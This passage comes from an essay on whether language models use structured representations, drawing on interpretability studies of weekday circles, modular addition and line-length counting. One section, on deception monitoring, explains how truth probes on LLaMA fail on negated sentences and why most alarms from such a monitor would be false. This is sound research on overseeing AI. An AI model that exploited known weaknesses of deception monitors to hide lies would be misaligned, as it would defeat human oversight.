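Editing a model's representation of a single city could provide better evidence. Suppose a model correctly says which of two cities is farther north, and a researcher moves its state for Rome along the latitude direction to a point between Paris and Oslo. If the model compares positions, it should now place Rome north of Paris and Madrid but still south of Oslo. If it stores a separate answer for each pair of cities, there is no reason to expect this pattern. Williams says that whether a model is sensitive to a given relation must be settled case by case, and that more experiments are needed.

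Even a successful edit would leave open whether the states represent places or only words about places. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków before most people have heard the news. A model that names Warsaw as the capital is then wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. Initial training rewards a model for predicting text, but later training can reward it for answers that human reviewers judge good, partly because of what the answers mean. Williams therefore takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the world.

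### What a lie detector would detect

An experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann shows how a probe that a company uses to monitor a chatbot for deception could go wrong. Yetman reports that they trained probes to separate true from false sentences using the activations of the language model LLaMA, with accuracies from 72.2% to 97.3%. On negated versions of the sentences, the same probes were far less accurate, in some cases worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in general.

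This result also limits Harding's argument that a probe's success on unseen examples shows that a correlation holds for a single underlying reason, as Shea requires. Unseen examples of the same sort may share the same accidental correlation. For example, someone who avoids green meat could judge any number of new pieces of meat correctly and still be wrong about green leaves.

If deception is merely decodable, an alarm shows only that the chatbot's state resembles states that went with deception in the probe's training examples. It may not even make deception likely. If 1 statement in 100 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of honest statements, then

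Pr(deceptive | alarm) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16,

so about five alarms in six are false.

If edits show that the chatbot uses the state, an alarm is also evidence about why the chatbot is giving its answer, and changing the state might prevent the deception. The edits would have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, since both can produce false sentences. A failed edit would not show that the state is unused. Yetman compares such cases to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same time, where preventing one fire would not save the house.

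The third claim would allow predictions about how the chatbot treats other statements. If the chatbot used relations among its states for truth, changing how it treats "the bridge is safe" should also change how it treats "the bridge is not safe" and "lorries can cross the bridge". Yetman notes that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* includes coherence among its conditions for belief, which presumably requires such connections. A company that only wants an alarm may not need these connections, just as a driver can rely on an oil light that contains no map of the engine.

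## When the geometry of a network's activations is used as structure

The seven days of the week fit on a circle, 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. If Monday is at 0°, Tuesday is at 51.4°, and turning another 154.3° to move three days forward leads to 205.7°, which is Friday. This also works across the end of the week. Saturday is at 257.1°, and four more days lead to 462.9°, which is the same place as 102.9°, or Wednesday.

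With seven starting days and delays of one to seven days, there are 49 such questions. A system could store 49 answers, or it could turn by 51.4° for each day and read off where it stops. The rule works only if the days are in suitable places. If someone exchanges Tuesday and Friday on the circle, a turn of one day from Monday ends at Friday. A list of answers would survive the exchange if its entries moved with the days. Of the 5,040 ways to put seven days in seven places, only 42 allow one fixed turn to stand for each delay. (They include some odd ones. The order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday works if each day counts as a turn of 102.9°.)

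A circle among a network's activations is therefore a sign that the network may be using relations among its states. But a network could represent the days of the week in a circle and still look up each of the 49 answers separately, so researchers also have to find out whether and how later layers use the circle.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so that totals wrapped round like hours on a clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered nearly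 all the other pairs correctly.

By then it was placing each number a at an angle wa on several circles, with a different w for each circle. Sines and cosines of the separate angles are enough to work out the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. If it used a single circle with the numbers in order, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Instead, it relies mainly on five circles that put neighbouring numbers further apart. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours about −2.

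Accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters removed the frequencies belonging to these circles, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the circles developed gradually before the network lost its memorised answers, so for part of its training it contained both a list of answers and a rule for calculating them.

Language models learn from ordinary text, but they contain circles too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is":

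| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the other day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did.

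So the two better models use the circle to represent which day a question is about, though they may still look up the answer instead of finding it by moving around the circle.

### A circle that does not turn

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the turn in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found ordinary addition instead. August is the eighth month, so for "six months after August" the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It combines the two numbers at layer 18. The months form a circle at the word "August", but where the answer forms, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

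When researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to print 14 (or sometimes 114). States copied from questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both totals mean March. When the model answered a month question wrongly, the copied state still gave the correct total in 63% of cases.

The model does use circles to add, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, do most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others there left it at 86%. The model uses many of the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours, which is good evidence that it follows a rule. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the last step, from 14 to February, so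 that step might still use a list.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had already reported the decimal circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three language models and described each number's position as a point on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. When they replaced the real activations for a number in GPT-J with a point on a fitted helix, they recovered up to 86% of the effect that the real activations had on the sum. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This control answers the worry that a helix could fit anything, but it scrambled only the researchers' description, without changing the order of the model's own states. They also could not isolate the step that combines two numbers into their sum.

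It is also unclear whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly to the Sunday side of Monday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and moved a model's state along it. The model's answers passed through the days in order, whereas moving the state in a straight line made them jump between days that weren't neighbours.

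However, Wurgaft and colleagues made this change close to the model's output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made it at layer 2 instead. The output barely changed while the state was near any one day, then changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time moved a day's state by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by little more than a minute.

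The weekday circle therefore looks like seven separate places with nothing between them. This makes it less rich, but a turning rule needs only seven places in the right order.

### Counting towards the margin

On a mechanical typewriter, a bell rings a few characters before the right margin. If the typist moves the margin stop, the bell still rings at the same distance from it. The typewriter doesn't need a separate instruction for each page width, because the bell depends on the carriage's position relative to the stop.

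*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) reports a comparable arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Much of the text that such models learn from has a fixed line width, so they have to predict where each line will break. They receive words and pieces of words as numbered units, with no indication of how many characters each contains. Yet when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

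One prompt had lines of at most 50 characters and ended partway through a line, after the 42 characters "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the number of characters in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active together, so their relative strengths help to identify the count. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also reports features whose activity rises to a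 peak and then falls as position increases.

The same activations form a twisting curve that spans only about six dimensions. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay in order along this curve. The ten features are spaced along it, and a mixture of two neighbouring features gives a point between them.

A simple linear probe could also predict the count very accurately, but that does not show that the model keeps its count on a straight line, like the marks on a ruler. A straight line would be of little use for the next step.

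### How a head compares count with width

An attention head measures how well the vectors for two words match by multiplying them component by component and adding up the results. The heads that detect the end of a line compare the current count with the line width, which the model records at the previous line break.

A simplified version uses a circle with 2° for each character (the numbers are only for illustration). A count of i is at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k is at 2k degrees. The head first turns the count forward by 10°, or five characters, so the strength of the match is

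cos(2° × (k − i − 5)).

A count of 45 and a width of 50 give a perfect match of 1, as do a count of 75 and a width of 80, but a count of 20 and a width of 50 give only 0.64. The same turn works for every width, as the typewriter's bell does. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers. That gives 2,250 for 45 and 50 but 6,000 for 75 and 80, so no particular product would indicate that five characters are left.

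The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the head's weights show the same pattern. Before the head acts on them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, and even then their similarity is only about 0.25, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After the head transforms them, the similarity is almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

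One of these heads responds in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the distances that matter, as a population code does. The model then combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. These two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

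### What the interventions showed

When the researchers removed the part of the activations that carries the count, predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activations for the true count and adding those for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only six dimensions.

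The researchers could also make the model miscount. The characters "@@" appear in records of changes to computer code, where they mark a place where it might make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length, attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to the "@@" instead, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Inserting "@@" also made the model miscount when the prompt asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the model seems to use the counts for more than one task.

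The swapped counts show that the network uses the feature state by state, and the way the heads work is evidence that it also uses relations between states. With counts and widths up to 150, there are 11,325 pairs in which the count is no larger than the width. If the widths need about as many dimensions as the counts, a head compares them with something like a 6 × 6 grid of numbers, which is far too small to hold a separate entry for each pair. The comparison can work for so many pairs only because the counts and widths lie on orderly curves. If 42 and 90 traded places on the count's curve, the head would have no separate entries to swap to compensate, just as consumer B in the heater had none. Gurnee and colleagues did not try this exchange, so the conclusion is inferred from the design of the heads.

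Gurnee and colleagues describe the features and the curve as two views of one object. In terms of features, a head is a grid of strengths that, for example, strongly links "35 to 50 characters so far" with "the previous line had 40 to 60". This description resembles a set of detectors and a list. In terms of the curve, the head makes a single twist. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is longer, and they call its extra length a "complexity tax".

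The detector description also does not explain why this grid of strengths is so regular, since a grid of strengths could describe a head with an arbitrary list just as well. Ten features can distinguish many more than ten counts only because neighbouring features overlap, and overlap is itself a relation among the features. The heater's consumer D, which interpolated between stored entries, is a closer comparison than consumer A.

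### Good predictions without the expected map

A network can predict well without having the structure one would expect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained on taxi rides. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. A network trained on random routes scored 100% when tested only one step ahead, but 50% when the test took full account of longer continuations. Such a network doesn't treat a corner as one place, because the continuations it accepts can depend on how the taxi got there.

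They ran a related test on two Othello networks, sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with another legal one. The network trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately because it could only continue familiar sequences of moves. But a network could pass this test without a map of the game, since a table of local patterns would also cope with an unexpected move.

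Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network approaches a new task after seeing little data. Their network predicted the paths of planets very accurately, but when it had to predict forces, its answers followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why this happened, reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion units of data.

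The later paper's title suggests a limit to what the failure shows. Kepler described the shapes of orbits correctly without knowing about the force behind them. A network could likewise use relations among a planet's positions without having anything that corresponds to relations among forces. The result is therefore evidence against a structural representation of Newtonian forces, but not against one of orbits. Whether a network uses structure depends on which relations are in question. For line-breaking, the only relations needed are the order and spacing of small whole numbers.

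### A word that has not appeared yet

At every word, the count depends on the language model's input, which is the text so far. The attention heads that produce the count attend back towards the last line break, multiply the number of tokens since then by an average length of about four characters, and correct for long and short words. Unlike the bump in a fly's compass, the count therefore doesn't persist when its input is gone.

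The next word is a better candidate. At "called", a feature for saying "aluminum" is already active, although the word isn't in the text. Together with the features for the approaching margin, it leads the model to print a line break instead. The model thus uses the relation between two quantities, the space left on the line and the length of the absent word. In the terms used for the heater, the model is running ahead. The text about atomic number 13 prompts the word, which follows almost at once.

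Rhyming requires a longer plan, because to avoid a forced rhyme a writer usually has to choose the last word of a line before writing the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues offered evidence in 2025 that a language model plans ahead in this way. This is closer to offline use, because the state for the rhyming word has to influence several words before that word appears. But the model could just be activating a single state in advance, much as rats learned to activate the code for a distant place for a reward. To show that the model uses relations among its states, researchers would have to show that it chooses the intermediate words by how the possible steps towards the rhyme are related to one another.

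### What each position would say of the counting case

Morgan could cite the count as an example of his view, because the ten features respond reliably to the text, relations among them match relations among counts, and the model uses them to decide what to print. But he would say the same if the attention heads looked up every pair in a list, so the twist that Gurnee and colleagues found does not favor his view over his opponents'.

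Nirshberg and Shapiro might imagine models with fewer features, from ten down to five and then two. The line breaks would get less accurate at each step, as the weights did with their coarser springs. But a model with only the features "short line" and "long line" could not determine how far a line of 42 characters was from a margin at 50 or 80.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would probably say that the heads exploit a similarity. They would predict that distorting the curve makes the line breaks proportionally worse, but no one has done this experiment yet. Their other test, the source of control, gives a different result, because the text determines the count at every word. The two tests also conflicted in the case of the storm alarm.

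Shea's account fits the details best. Each state correlates with a number of characters, and the relation between a count and a width corresponds to how much of the line is left. The vectors for equal counts and widths are already the most similar before any of these heads processes them, so this relation doesn't exist merely because the heads respond to it. The two grounds of content, correlation and correspondence, can also fail separately. Inserting "@@" disrupts the correlation between the model's states and the text, while a head with the wrong twist would compute the wrong amount of space left even if the count and the width were both correct.

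Facchin would classify the curve as a structural space, because the model has only one count at any one word. His requirement that the parts of a map exist at the same time is easier to meet here than usual, since the count at the current word and the width at the last line break are both present when an attention head compares them. But he could still ask whether the count or the width is a representation at all, because a typewriter's bell also depends on the distance to the margin, and nobody thinks a typewriter contains a representation of the page. A defender could reply that Haiku also takes the next word into account, breaking the line before "aluminum" but not before "tin", while a typewriter's bell rings at the same point whatever word comes next.
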